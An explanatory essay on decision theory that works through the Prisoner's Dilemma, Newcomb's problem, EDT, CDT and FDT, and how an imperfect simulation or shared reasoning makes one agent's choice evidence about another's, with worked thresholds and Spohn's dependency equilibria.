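# Imperfect mutual simulation as a source of knowledge of another agent's choices

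## What it means to know another agent's choice better than chance

How well a choice turns out often depends on what someone else chooses. Decision theory and game theory study such choices, often assuming that the agents cannot communicate. Even then, each agent may know a good deal about how the other thinks. An agent may have watched the other in similar situations, or may imagine being in the other's place and see which options look attractive. If the other is a computer program, the agent may be able to run part of it. Guesses made in these ways are often wrong, but they can be right more often than a coin toss would be.

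Philosophers say that two agents simulate each other when each has a rough working model of the other. The simulation is imperfect because it predicts the other's choice correctly only some of the time. The main dispute is whether an agent whose own choice is a sign of what the other will choose should take that into account when choosing. This dispute grew out of two older puzzles, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

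### The giving game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each choose between a cooperative act and a selfish one. Each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both act selfishly than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two accomplices in separate cells.

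A version without prisons is easier to calculate with. Ann and Ben sit in separate rooms, and each may pay 1 to give the other 3. Paying is cooperating; keeping the money is defecting. Game theorists know this as the donation game, and *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. If c is the cost of giving and b the benefit of receiving, mutual giving leaves each player with b − c, a lone giver loses c, and a lone receiver gains b. With c = 1 and b = 3 the payoffs are these:

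| | Ben pays | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann pays** | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann −1, Ben 3 |
| **Ann keeps** | Ann 3, Ben −1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben pays, Ann gets 3 by keeping and 2 by paying. If Ben keeps, she gets 0 by keeping and −1 by paying. Keeping leaves her better off by 1 whatever Ben does, so game theorists say that keeping *dominates* paying.

Real people have ordinary reasons to pay anyway, so the puzzle has to exclude them. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the usual assumptions: the players want only their own money, will never face each other again, cannot retaliate, and do not care what anyone thinks of them. Ann and Ben are also unrelated. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* applies Hamilton's rule, biology's test for when natural selection favours helping a relative, to the same game. By that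 rule, full siblings should give whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. If Ann still has a reason to pay, it must lie in some connection between her choice and Ben's.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Newcomb's problem replaces the second player with a predictor. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one with $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. Earlier, a predictor with a good record studied her and put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take only that box. Her choice now cannot change what the box holds.

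Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of those who take one box and 90% of those who take two. Neal calculates that one-boxers can then expect $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Yet taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box holds. This closely resembles the giving game. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis argued that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle, with each prisoner's choice serving as a prediction of the other's.

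An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on that act. She takes one box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Her choice cannot affect what the box contains, so she takes both.

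In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed another rule, FDT, under which an agent chooses as if setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is computed. On their account, the predictor has a representation of the chooser's procedure in his head. The procedure's output therefore appears in both his forecast and her act, and she does best if that output is "one box". Followers of EDT and FDT cooperate against a psychological twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while followers of CDT defect.

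EDT and FDT differ when a correlation doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an old example, an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, in a world where smoking does not cause cancer. An agent following the simplest version of EDT refrains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Agents following FDT or CDT smoke, because the lesion contains no model of the decision.

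### Accuracy, base rate and dependence

A forecaster can predict people's choices with 90% success without knowing anything about them individually. Suppose 1,000 people play the giving game, of whom 900 pay and 100 keep. A forecaster who predicts "will pay" for every player is right 90% of the time. The share of people who choose an act is its *base rate*, and this forecaster's success rate is just the base rate of paying. Neal notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi raised the same worry about Newcomb's predictor, since a high overall success rate does not guarantee a high rate for each act separately.

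What matters to a player is whether the forecast would have differed had she been someone who acts differently. Let Ben be the forecaster, and let him pay exactly those players whom he expects to pay. The *dependence* of his act on Ann's, d for short, is

d = P(Ben pays | Ann pays) − P(Ben pays | Ann keeps),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If Ben expects everyone to pay, both probabilities are 1 and d = 0, despite his 90% accuracy. Ann receives her 3 whether she pays or not. Compare him with two other forecasters facing the same 1,000 people:

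| Forecaster | Right about the 900 who pay | Right about the 100 who keep | Accuracy | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects everyone to pay | 900 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Suspects 30 payers and 60 keepers of keeping | 870 | 60 | 93% | 0.57 |
| Is right about 80% of each group | 720 | 80 | 80% | 0.60 |

The forecaster in the middle row beats the base rate by only three points, yet its dependence (d) is 0.57. In the bottom row, accuracy is below the base rate, but d is the highest in the table. The measures diverge because accuracy gives more weight to the common act, while dependence weights both acts equally, however rare one is.

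Suppose the forecaster is equally accurate about both acts, with accuracy r. Ben then pays a payer with probability r and a keeper with probability 1 − r, so d = r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1. An accuracy of 50% gives d = 0, 75% gives 0.5, and 90% gives 0.8. If the accuracies differ, d is their sum minus 1. Lewis used their average, which equals (1 + d)/2. The forecaster who expects everyone to pay is right about 100% of payers and 0% of keepers, so the average is 50%, no better than a coin toss. For a follower of EDT, paying is worth 3d − 1 more than keeping, so she pays when d exceeds one third.

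Those figures apply to an onlooker who knows nothing particular about Ann, but the d relevant to Ann's decision must account for everything she knows. Neal's example about Newcomb's problem also applies here. Half the players pay with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, each using a private random device to decide. Ben can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot predict what the devices will do. He expects the first group to pay and the second to keep, and he is right 80% of the time, well above the base rate of 50%, so d is 0.6 for an onlooker.

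Ann, however, knows which odds she chose. If she belongs to the first group, she can work out that Ben expects her to pay, and that he will expect it even if her device comes up "keep". For her, d is therefore 0. Knowing her own odds *screens off* her act, meaning that the act gives her no further evidence about Ben. So a forecast can be accurate, and even beat the base rate by a wide margin, without giving the agent any reason to treat her act as evidence about the forecaster.

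Ignorance can have the opposite effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias: if the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the second, although no toss affects another. The choices of similar people can be like tosses of such a coin. Suppose Ann thinks Ben is the same sort of person as she is, and what she knows about such people amounts to having seen two of them play, one who paid and one who kept. By a formula of Neal's, her own paying should raise her probability that Ben pays from 1/2 to 2/3, and her keeping should lower it to 1/3, so d is 1/3. If she had seen twenty such people, evenly split, d would be about 0.05, and with a thousand it would be about 0.001. If she knew for certain what share of them pay, and knew that each chose independently, d would be 0. Ann's act is evidence about Ben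 only because she is still learning what people like the two of them do.

### Similarity and prediction

Nobody in the coin example forecasts anything. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, distinguishes this kind of connection from the kind in Newcomb's problem. In the *similarity route*, Ann and Ben reason alike, so whatever leads her to pay probably leads him to pay too, even if he has no view about her. In the *prediction route*, Ben forecasts Ann's choice and responds to that forecast. He may think completely differently from her, as long as the forecast is good.

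The prediction route makes a demand that is easy to overlook, since Ben has to act on what he foresees. Let him pay with probability x when he expects Ann to pay and with probability y when he expects her to keep, and let his forecasts have accuracy r for both acts. If Ann pays, he pays with probability rx + (1 − r)y; if she keeps, with probability (1 − r)x + ry. The difference is

d = (2r − 1)(x − y).

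If Ben predicts Ann's choice correctly 90% of the time and always does what he expects her to do, d is 0.8. With the same accuracy, if he pays only half the time when he expects her to pay, and never when he expects her to keep her money, d drops to 0.4. If he predicts her perfectly but always keeps his money, d is 0. The predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box by a fixed rule, so x and y are stipulated. When two players are each acting in their own interest, we have to explain why either would adopt such a rule.

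The routes can overlap, since a person who predicts another by asking "what would I do?" relies on similarity to make a forecast. Dependence can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Finnveden imagines people in a circle, each of whom may give money to the neighbour on her right and usually learns beforehand whether that neighbour gave. Each can regard her own choice as evidence about the neighbour on her left, whose choice she has not seen, but it adds little to what she usually already knows about the neighbour on her right.

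### What makes a simulation partial

Lewis regarded simulation as the model case of prediction. The predictor builds a replica of a person, puts it in a replica of her predicament, and watches what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or marks on paper. Its value for prediction depends on how well it matches the person in the respects that affect her decision, and it can fall short there in several ways.

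An imperfect model of another agent may lack some of that agent's inputs. A model of Ann that reasons exactly as she does can still reach the wrong answer if it leaves out the letter she read this morning. A model may also be too coarse, for example if it uses a short list of character traits in place of her train of thought. If it has too little computing time, it may stop early and report Ann's first inclination when she would have gone on to change her mind. Random errors can also affect the result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare predictor and agent to two calculators working on the same sum. A cosmic ray might corrupt one of them, but the display of either is still good evidence about the other. They hold that an imperfect model weakens the connection without removing it.

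Suppose the simulation is subject to random error. With probability m it works and outputs Ann's actual choice. Otherwise its answer is unrelated to her choice and is "pay" with probability g. The forecast is then "pay" with probability m + (1 − m)g if she pays, and (1 − m)g if she keeps. The difference is m, whatever the value of g. A simulation that works 40% of the time and tosses a coin the rest of the time is therefore right 70% of the time, and if Ben does whatever he forecasts Ann will do, d = 0.4.

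Systematic error can be far more damaging. If the model always stops at the same early stage and outputs "pay", its predictions will usually be right in a generous population, but d will be 0. A sufficiently detailed simulation, however, might leave Ann unsure whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one.

### Where dependence comes from, and whether it is influence

When one agent has partial knowledge of another, we should therefore ask where the dependence between them comes from and whether it entitles either of them to claim influence over the other. The source matters because it determines how fragile the dependence is. In the coin example, Ann's evidence about Ben weakens as she learns more about people like them. If Ben is instead running a good model of her whole deliberation, more population statistics need not make any difference.

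Philosophers disagree deeply about whether an agent's choice influences the choice of someone who decides alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperation with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign but brings nothing about. Lewis thought the same however certain the prisoners might be that they will decide alike, so even d = 1 would not have changed his mind. Leslie (1991) imagined a person with an exact double in another half of the universe, so that if one throws a stone the other does too. He called this "quasi-causing" and admitted that it is not true causation, but held that it is just as good for getting things done. However, his case depends on a double who cannot fail to match, and a partial simulation regularly fails to match.

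Finnveden measures an agent's perceived "acausal influence" by d itself, with no minimum, but only where the correlation comes from a belief that the agents may be following similar algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares instead use *subjunctive dependence*, which holds when two physical systems compute the same function. This criterion would include Newcomb's predictor and exclude the smoking lesion, however strongly the lesion correlates with smoking. It is less clear what the criterion implies if Ben shares some of Ann's reasoning and guesses the rest.

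## Two prisoners who are poor replicas of each other

The most ordinary source of dependence between two choices is that the people making them are alike. Ben only has to be somewhat like Ann and face the same decision for the same stakes; he doesn't have to scan her brain or study her record. Lewis used this to argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, and that the players need only be slightly alike.

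### The partner's choice as a prediction

Lewis retells the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's boxes. Each of two prisoners, in separate rooms, can take a transparent box with $1,000 in it. A prisoner who leaves the box gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner then receives $1,000,000. One prisoner's winnings are as follows:

| | Other prisoner leaves the $1,000 | Other prisoner takes it |
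|---|---|---|
| **She leaves the $1,000** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes it** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the same four amounts as in Newcomb's problem, but there the million depends on a forecast, while here it depends on what another prisoner does. Lewis connects the two problems by asking which features of the forecast matter. It need not come before the choice, as long as the chooser cannot affect it. Nor does anyone have to predict what she will do. A machine could pay out the million whenever some process ends in a way that would justify predicting that she leaves the thousand.

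One way to predict a person's choice is to see what a replica of her does when facing a replica of that choice. If she gets her million exactly when the replica leaves its thousand, she still faces Newcomb's problem. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, as the other prisoner is. The other prisoner is unlikely to be an exact copy, but Lewis holds that "even a poor replica may have some significant degree of predictive power".

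The two prisoners' choices are connected only by the prisoners' similarity. One prisoner's choice is a "prediction" of the other's only in the sense that someone who knew the first choice would have grounds for a guess about the second.

### How poor the replica can be

Suppose a prisoner follows EDT. Let A be the probability that the other leaves the thousand if she leaves hers, and B the probability that the other takes it if she takes hers. Leaving the thousand is worth A × $1,000,000 to her. Taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − B) × $1,000,000. Leaving it is therefore better when

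A + B − 1 > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001.

The left side is d, so the condition is that the average of A and B exceeds 0.5005. Lewis calls this average the "average estimated reliability" of the replica. It is estimated because A and B are the prisoner's own degrees of belief.

This threshold is barely better than a coin toss, and a replica can meet it while being wrong most of the time about one of the acts. Neal considers a chooser who thinks she has a 20% chance of the million if she leaves the thousand and a 10% chance if she takes it. The average reliability is 0.55, well above the threshold, so under EDT she should give up a certain $1,000 even though she would then have an 80% chance of getting nothing. Neal suspects that some people who think of themselves as followers of EDT would hesitate to do this in Newcomb's problem, though they might well cooperate in the matching Prisoner's Dilemma.

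Lewis's game is a giving game with unequal stakes: a prisoner pays $1,000 to give the other $1,000,000. The same calculation works for any cost c and benefit b. Paying is worth b × P(other pays | I pay) − c, and keeping is worth b × P(other pays | I keep). Subtracting one from the other leaves bd − c, so a follower of EDT pays exactly when

d > c/b.

The condition does not depend on how likely the other prisoner is to cooperate overall. Hamilton's rule has the same form, with genetic relatedness (one half for full siblings) in place of d.

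For Ann and Ben this gives the familiar threshold of 1/3, or an average accuracy of 2/3. A replica good enough for Lewis's prisoners can be hundreds of times too weak for them. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, gives an example at the other extreme, a Newcomb problem in which the opaque box holds at most $1,100:

| Stakes | Cost | Benefit | d must exceed | Average accuracy must exceed |
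|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners with boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Giving game | 1 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Opaque box with $1,100 | $1,000 | $1,100 | 0.909 | 0.9545 |

Lewis accepted that followers of EDT and CDT sometimes agree that each prisoner should take the thousand. This happens when the prisoners are too unlike each other, when both tend to choose at random, or when the reward is too small compared with the cost. Lewis thought one could still call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem.

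### Whether a replica leaves a real dilemma

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem cannot be the same. In Badici's account of the objection, a prisoner faces a Newcomb problem only if she is highly confident that the other is a reliable replica of her. But then she can no longer take seriously the two outcomes in which one of them takes the thousand and the other leaves it. Without those outcomes, she isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann were sure that Ben would do as she does, she would be choosing between 2 and 0.

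The objection has some force against stories about perfect twins. Badici answers that Lewis never asked for high confidence, and the thresholds support this answer. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben is as likely to pay as to keep, and that d is exactly 1/3. She then expects the two of them to act differently one time in three. At Lewis's own threshold, with even odds, the prisoners act differently 49.95% of the time. In both cases, all four outcomes remain possible. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also defends Lewis against Bermúdez.

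In an older objection, Howard Sobel argues that two prisoners can be almost certain to act alike without facing Newcomb's problem. A prisoner might be nearly certain that she will leave the thousand and, on separate grounds, nearly certain that the other will too. If each leaves it with probability 0.99, independently, their acts match 98% of the time, yet d is 0. Badici grants this but replies that a replica, in Lewis's sense, must resemble the prisoner in how she reasons, not just in what she decides.

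Bermúdez later added that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a game between two parties with their own interests, while Newcomb's predictor only predicts what the chooser will do. Neal considers this a dispute about words because it doesn't affect what the players should do. Badici argues that even the predictor has a preference, which is to be right. The contrast matters less for Lewis because he relies on the prisoners' likeness, which doesn't require either of them to have a motive for rewarding generosity. If he relied on prediction, he would have to explain why a selfish partner rewards a prisoner whom she expects to be generous.

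### What one choice reveals about other people

Lewis does not say where a prisoner should get her probabilities. Neal calculates them for two embezzlers who face Lewis's stakes. The earlier figures for Ann and the people she had seen play come from the same formula.

Let q be the share of people like Ann and Ben who would pay. Ann doesn't know q, but she regards herself as typical of the group and knows nothing more specific about how Ben decides. Neal describes her uncertainty with a Beta(a, a) distribution, a standard way to represent beliefs about an unknown share. It is symmetric around one half and corresponds roughly to having seen 2a such people, half of whom paid. Ann considers every value of q equally likely when a = 1, and is confident that q is close to one half when a is large.

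Her own choice adds one more case to the record. If she pays, her estimate of q, and so her probability that Ben pays, becomes (a + 1)/(2a + 1). If she keeps, it becomes a/(2a + 1). Therefore

d = 1/(2a + 1).

With a = 1, the earlier case of one payer and one keeper, Ann breaks even exactly: paying is worth 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 to her, and keeping is worth 3 × 1/3 = 1. For other values of a, a follower of EDT would find these advantages in paying, or in leaving the thousand:

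| a | Equivalent number of people seen | d | Advantage in the giving game | Advantage with Lewis's stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 | $499,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0 | $332,333 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.048 | −0.86 | $46,619 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.005 | −0.99 | $3,975 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.001 | −1.00 | −$1 |

In general, the number of cases, 2a, must be smaller than b/c − 1. With Lewis's stakes, a must be below about 500, so a prisoner can have seen almost a thousand people make the choice and still have an evidential reason to turn down the thousand on offer. In the giving game, evidence equivalent to seeing two people choose is already enough to remove that reason to give.

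More data weaken the evidence because Ann's act is one more observation, and the more she already has, the less it can move her estimate. After n cases, d is 1/(n + 1), whether most of those people paid or most kept. For any distribution of q with mean μ, d equals the variance of q divided by μ(1 − μ). When Ann knows q exactly, the variance is 0, and so is d. Neal points out that this holds whatever physical causes the two of them share. Her act can reveal something about these common factors only if she doesn't already know them fully.

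In the giving game, however, if Ann has a completely open mind about q (a = 1), she only breaks even by paying. She has a positive reason to pay only if a is below 1, which means she expects people like her to lean strongly one way but doesn't know which. As a approaches 0, she becomes sure that either all of them pay or all of them keep, and d approaches 1.

### Whether payers do better

Neal agrees that followers of EDT and CDT choose differently in such cases, but he thinks the rational choice is to keep, because nobody has made an individual prediction about Ann. Ben may be a fairly good simulation of her, but he is an equally good simulation of anyone else of the same type, so Ann's act is evidence about a whole population. Neal therefore compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to a Newcomb problem in which the predictor fills everyone's box according to what most people do, and he defends taking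 both boxes in that problem.

He also asks whether people who cooperate end up richer. If the players all come from one population and meet in random pairs, a payer receives 3q − 1 on average and a keeper 3q, so payers do worse by 1. Payers can have an advantage only if there are several groups that differ in generosity and each person meets someone from her own group. For example, there might be two groups of equal size, with 90% paying in one and 10% in the other.

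| | Average for payers | Average for keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Generous group | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Ungenerous group | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Everyone together | 1.46 | 0.54 |

Payers do worse within each group but better overall, because nine payers in ten belong to the generous group. For someone who doesn't know her own group, d is 0.64, nearly twice what the giving game requires. A follower of EDT uses the bottom row to decide, and pays. Neal says that Ann cannot choose her group, so she should use the rows above, where keepers do better each time. He suspects that the wish to cooperate anyway comes from a moral feeling that the game's assumptions exclude.

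The bottom row describes what Ann can expect if she knows nothing about her group, so the averages alone cannot settle the two sides' disagreement over whether good news that she cannot bring about should count in favour of an act. Neal also suggests that people are tempted to reason as EDT recommends when they are very unsure what causes their decisions. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013), in *Evidential equilibria*, hold that people in one-off games under uncertainty often treat their own acts as a sign of what others will do.

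### When an inclination already carries the news

Ann may be able to tell which group she belongs to. Suppose people in the generous group feel a pull towards paying and people in the other group don't. If Ann notices the pull, she can infer that Ben probably feels it too and will pay with probability 0.9. She then learns nothing more about him by paying. Her d falls from 0.64 to 0, so she keeps her money even if she follows EDT.

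This is the *tickle defence*, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s to show that a follower of EDT need not give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains the name with an imagined chooser in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in his little finger whenever the million is in the box. The tickle would give him all the evidence that his act could. Real choosers have no such tickle, but Eells thought that knowledge of their own beliefs and desires was equally good.

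Call those beliefs and desires T, and let C be the common cause of Ann's and Ben's choices. Eells's main assumption is that C can affect what Ann does only by affecting T. Once T is given, C makes no difference to her act:

P(Ann pays | T and C) = P(Ann pays | T and not C).

It follows that, given T, her act is no evidence about C. If Ben's choice is connected with hers only through C, then

P(Ben pays | Ann pays and T) = P(Ben pays | T).

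So T screens off her act. Bermúdez takes a similar view of realistic Newcomb problems. According to Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Bermúdez claims that a chooser in such a case can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before deciding, and that her act then adds nothing to that information.

The defence requires Ann to know her own beliefs and desires, and philosophers have disagreed about how she could. Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose using the beliefs she expects to have once she has decided. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, models deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent learns about her beliefs and desires. According to Khan, this process leads a follower of EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But in Death in Damascus, a traveller tries to avoid Death, who is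 good at predicting where she will go. Khan finds that the result of deliberation there depends on exactly how the tickle operates.

*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* objects to the demand for self-knowledge. An agent can choose the act with the highest expected value, given her actual beliefs and desires, without knowing what they are. If her desires are partly hidden from her, her act can still give her evidence about them. The post also doubts that deliberation will supply the missing self-knowledge. An agent who is still deciding may be fairly confident of what she will do, but she is not yet certain, so she can still learn something from doing it.

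Ahmed gives the most important reply for the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He accepts the tickle defence for smoking but not for the two prisoners. As Neal quotes him, Ahmed grants that if the prisoners share only an inclination to take the thousand, a prisoner who notices her inclination has already learnt what her act would show. But they may instead share "a chancy mechanism of deliberation". Then knowing what she wanted at the start, or which way she leaned halfway through, would not tell her how the deliberation ends, which she can learn only by deciding. Until then, either decision would be evidence of what the other prisoner decides.

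Neal finds this odd, since Ahmed dismisses the corresponding possibility that the smoking lesion works by changing people's decision rule. Ahmed argued that the lesion would have to promote smoking even among people who don't know about the correlation, for whom the choice of decision rule makes no difference. Neal answers with a story in which everyone knows about the correlation and wants to smoke, so only their decision rules could differ. The story shows that such a lesion is conceivable. The smoking case is still more far-fetched, because a lesion that causes both cancer and belief in a theory of rational choice would be very strange, whereas two people who weigh the same reasons for and against paying obviously share some of their reasoning.

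Whether Ahmed's reply helps in the giving game depends on how much of their reasoning the players share, and at what stage. Suppose Ann and Ben both feel torn, and each knows it. With probability m, the argument that finally persuades one of them also persuades the other; otherwise they decide independently. Before Ann decides, d equals m, however much she introspects, and she has an evidential reason to pay if m exceeds 1/3. But if they share only the early part of their reasoning, something private, such as a mood or a stray memory, may settle the matter at the end. In that case, Ann's inclination already reflects everything they have in common by the final stage, and the tickle defence works. Ahmed has shown that self-knowledge need not reduce d to 0, but not that it leaves d above any particular threshold.

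### An equilibrium that allows for dependence

So far Ann's beliefs about Ben have come from outside the game. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn tries to build the dependence into the idea of a solution. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept, the players choose independently and neither can gain by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium of the giving game is for both to keep. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows the choices to be connected by a mediator, who draws a pair of acts at random and tells each player only her own part. But Ann can always gain 1 by ignoring an instruction to pay, so both keep here too.

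Spohn changes what a player compares. Start with a joint probability distribution over the pairs of acts, which may contain any dependence at all. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for each player, every act x that has positive probability does at least as well as every alternative y, when the player evaluates each act with the probabilities conditional on it:

Σ P(z | x) u(x, z) ≥ Σ P(z | y) u(y, z),

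where z runs over the other player's acts and u is the payoff. In effect, both players follow EDT and hold beliefs that fit together.

If both acts have positive probability, each must be at least as good as the other, so they must be equally good. In the giving game, this means d is exactly 1/3. Ann's open-minded belief about q, with a = 1, meets this condition. It gives probability 1/3 to both paying, 1/3 to both keeping, and 1/6 to each mixed outcome, which makes each act worth 1. Spohn's payoffs correspond to c = 1 and b = 2, with one unit added to every outcome. In every equilibrium he lists where both acts have positive probability, d is 1/2, which is again c/b.

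Mutual cooperation is harder to analyse because, if Ann is certain to pay, the probability that Ben pays given that she keeps is undefined, as it involves dividing by 0. Spohn therefore treats certainty as the limit of distributions in which every outcome is possible. For example, suppose both pay with probability 98.98%, both keep with probability 1%, and each mixed outcome has probability 0.01%. If Ann pays, Ben almost certainly pays, and her expected payoff is nearly 2. If she keeps, Ben pays only about 1% of the time, and her expected payoff is about 0.03. As the 1% shrinks towards 0 and the probabilities of the mixed outcomes shrink faster, paying remains the better act, and in the limit both players certainly pay. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium, and it is the best one for both players.

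The result depends on what Ben does in the rare cases in which Ann keeps. The example assumes that he then nearly always keeps too. If he were instead assumed to pay regardless, Ann would do better to keep. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions for such boundary cases, and *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that some Nash equilibria no longer qualify under a stricter rule than Spohn's. But Ann cannot learn what Ben would actually do from any definition of the boundary.

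The concept of dependency equilibrium is also very permissive. Spohn proves that a pair of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if both players do at least as well as in some Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including the one in which both keep. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the result to players with private information, where any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for everyone qualifies. These results show which beliefs would make cooperation consistent with EDT, but they give Ann no reason to hold those beliefs. The same is true of a variant in *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), where the modeller has to supply a graph specifying which players' choices may depend on one another.

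Spohn thought of these equilibria in 1982 but at first dismissed them as nonsense, because they seemed to require each player's choice to depend causally on the other's. In his later paper, he tries to explain this dependence by separating a decision from the act that carries it out. Neither act influences the other, but he treats the two decisions as extended in time, so they can influence each other. This would be easy to understand if the prisoners could talk beforehand, but he holds that they should see their decisions as entangled even if they cannot communicate, because only then can each achieve the best conditional expected utility.

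That argument shows that Ann would benefit from being entangled with Ben, which is no evidence that she is. Spohn himself allows that one may picture the prisoners' decisions as separate, in which case both defect. He also allows that a player may doubt whether the other is rational in Spohn's sense. If Ann assigns probability h to Ben's decision being tied to hers, and thinks it is otherwise unrelated, then d = h, and she again needs a value above 1/3. Evidence for a value that high has to come from what she knows about Ben.

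## A predictor who knows only what people like you tend to do

Such evidence can come from the record of how similar people have chosen. Neal imagines a Newcomb predictor who relies only on this record and never models anyone's reasoning. The predictor puts each participant into a category, looks up how often people in that category take one box, and fills the opaque box accordingly. Neal wanted a case that somebody could stage today, because Ahmed had called Newcomb's problem science fiction and Bermúdez had asked for a fully described case in which a rational chooser could have the required probabilities.

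### From records to forecasts

The categories combine ordinary facts. One of Neal's examples is people born in North America who have taken no philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Such facts can help predict a choice without causing it. Height probably has little effect on the choice, but shorter people are more often women, and women may choose differently from men on average. Neal assumes only that groups differ in how they tend to choose, as they do in most other habits.

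For each category, the predictor needs to know its share of the population and the share of its members who take one box. Sampling gives him the first figure. The second is harder to get, because people may answer a hypothetical question one way and act differently when the money is real. So Neal's predictor lies to a sample of people, telling them that they are facing a real Newcomb problem and that his accuracy is, say, 70%. He supports this with false evidence, such as bribed witnesses who claim to have played before. Then he checks whether people's choices would allow 70% accuracy. If not, he tries a lower figure on new people. Once the claimed accuracy matches what he can achieve, he can run the game honestly, and later participants will have true evidence of his accuracy.

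This procedure could fail if people who hear "70%" were predictable only 65% of the time, those who hear "65%" only 60%, and so on down to a coin toss. Neal thinks this is unlikely, because a lower figure may lead more people to take both boxes but gives them no obvious reason to become less predictable.

He also cites a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people, falsely, that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, mostly about Prisoner's Dilemmas. Of these, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. That gives d = 0.41, above the giving game's threshold of 1/3. It is probably an overestimate, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people, and only about a dollar was at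 stake.

To see how a record becomes a forecast, take 1,000 people in two groups, with proportions from one of Neal's examples:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| **Large group (800 people)** | 40 | 760 |
| **Small group (200 people)** | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts that each person will do what most of their group does, he is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). Neal's version of Newcomb's problem requires the same accuracy, R, for both. If the predictor instead forecasts "one box" for everyone in the small group and a random 13.9% of the large group, he is right about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, though this lowers d from 0.63 to 0.54. In another of Neal's examples, with three groups, the highest accuracy he can achieve equally for both is 70.7%. Both 77% and 70.7% are enough for the giving game, which requires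 66.7%.

More detailed categories should give better forecasts, but there are soon too many to count. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce over a million categories. Neal suggests a statistical model that considers attributes only in pairs, which needs 231 parameters for twenty attributes. The predictor can use it to sort people into about ten bands, from least to most likely to take one box, and then observe a new sample from each band, which gives valid counts even if the model is wrong.

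### What the participant must not know

These are the accuracies an onlooker would calculate. Neal shows how a participant's knowledge can make them irrelevant to her, using a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant says yes, and she also knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and she learns nothing more from her choice.

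In the two-group example, suppose a participant knows that she belongs to the large group and that the predictor forecasts "one box" for 13.9% of it. Her chance of finding the million is 13.9% whichever act she chooses, so d is 0. The evidence survives if she doesn't know her group, even if she knows all the other numbers. Of the 150 one-boxers, 110 belong to the small group, where the million is certain, and 40 belong to the large group, where the chance is 13.9%. If she takes one box, her probability of finding the million is therefore

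(110 × 1 + 40 × 0.139) / 150 = 0.77.

The agent's act is evidence about which group she belongs to, and her group determines the prediction. She could easily not know her group if the predictor sorts people by brain volume or gene variants, but she would almost certainly know it if he sorts them by age.

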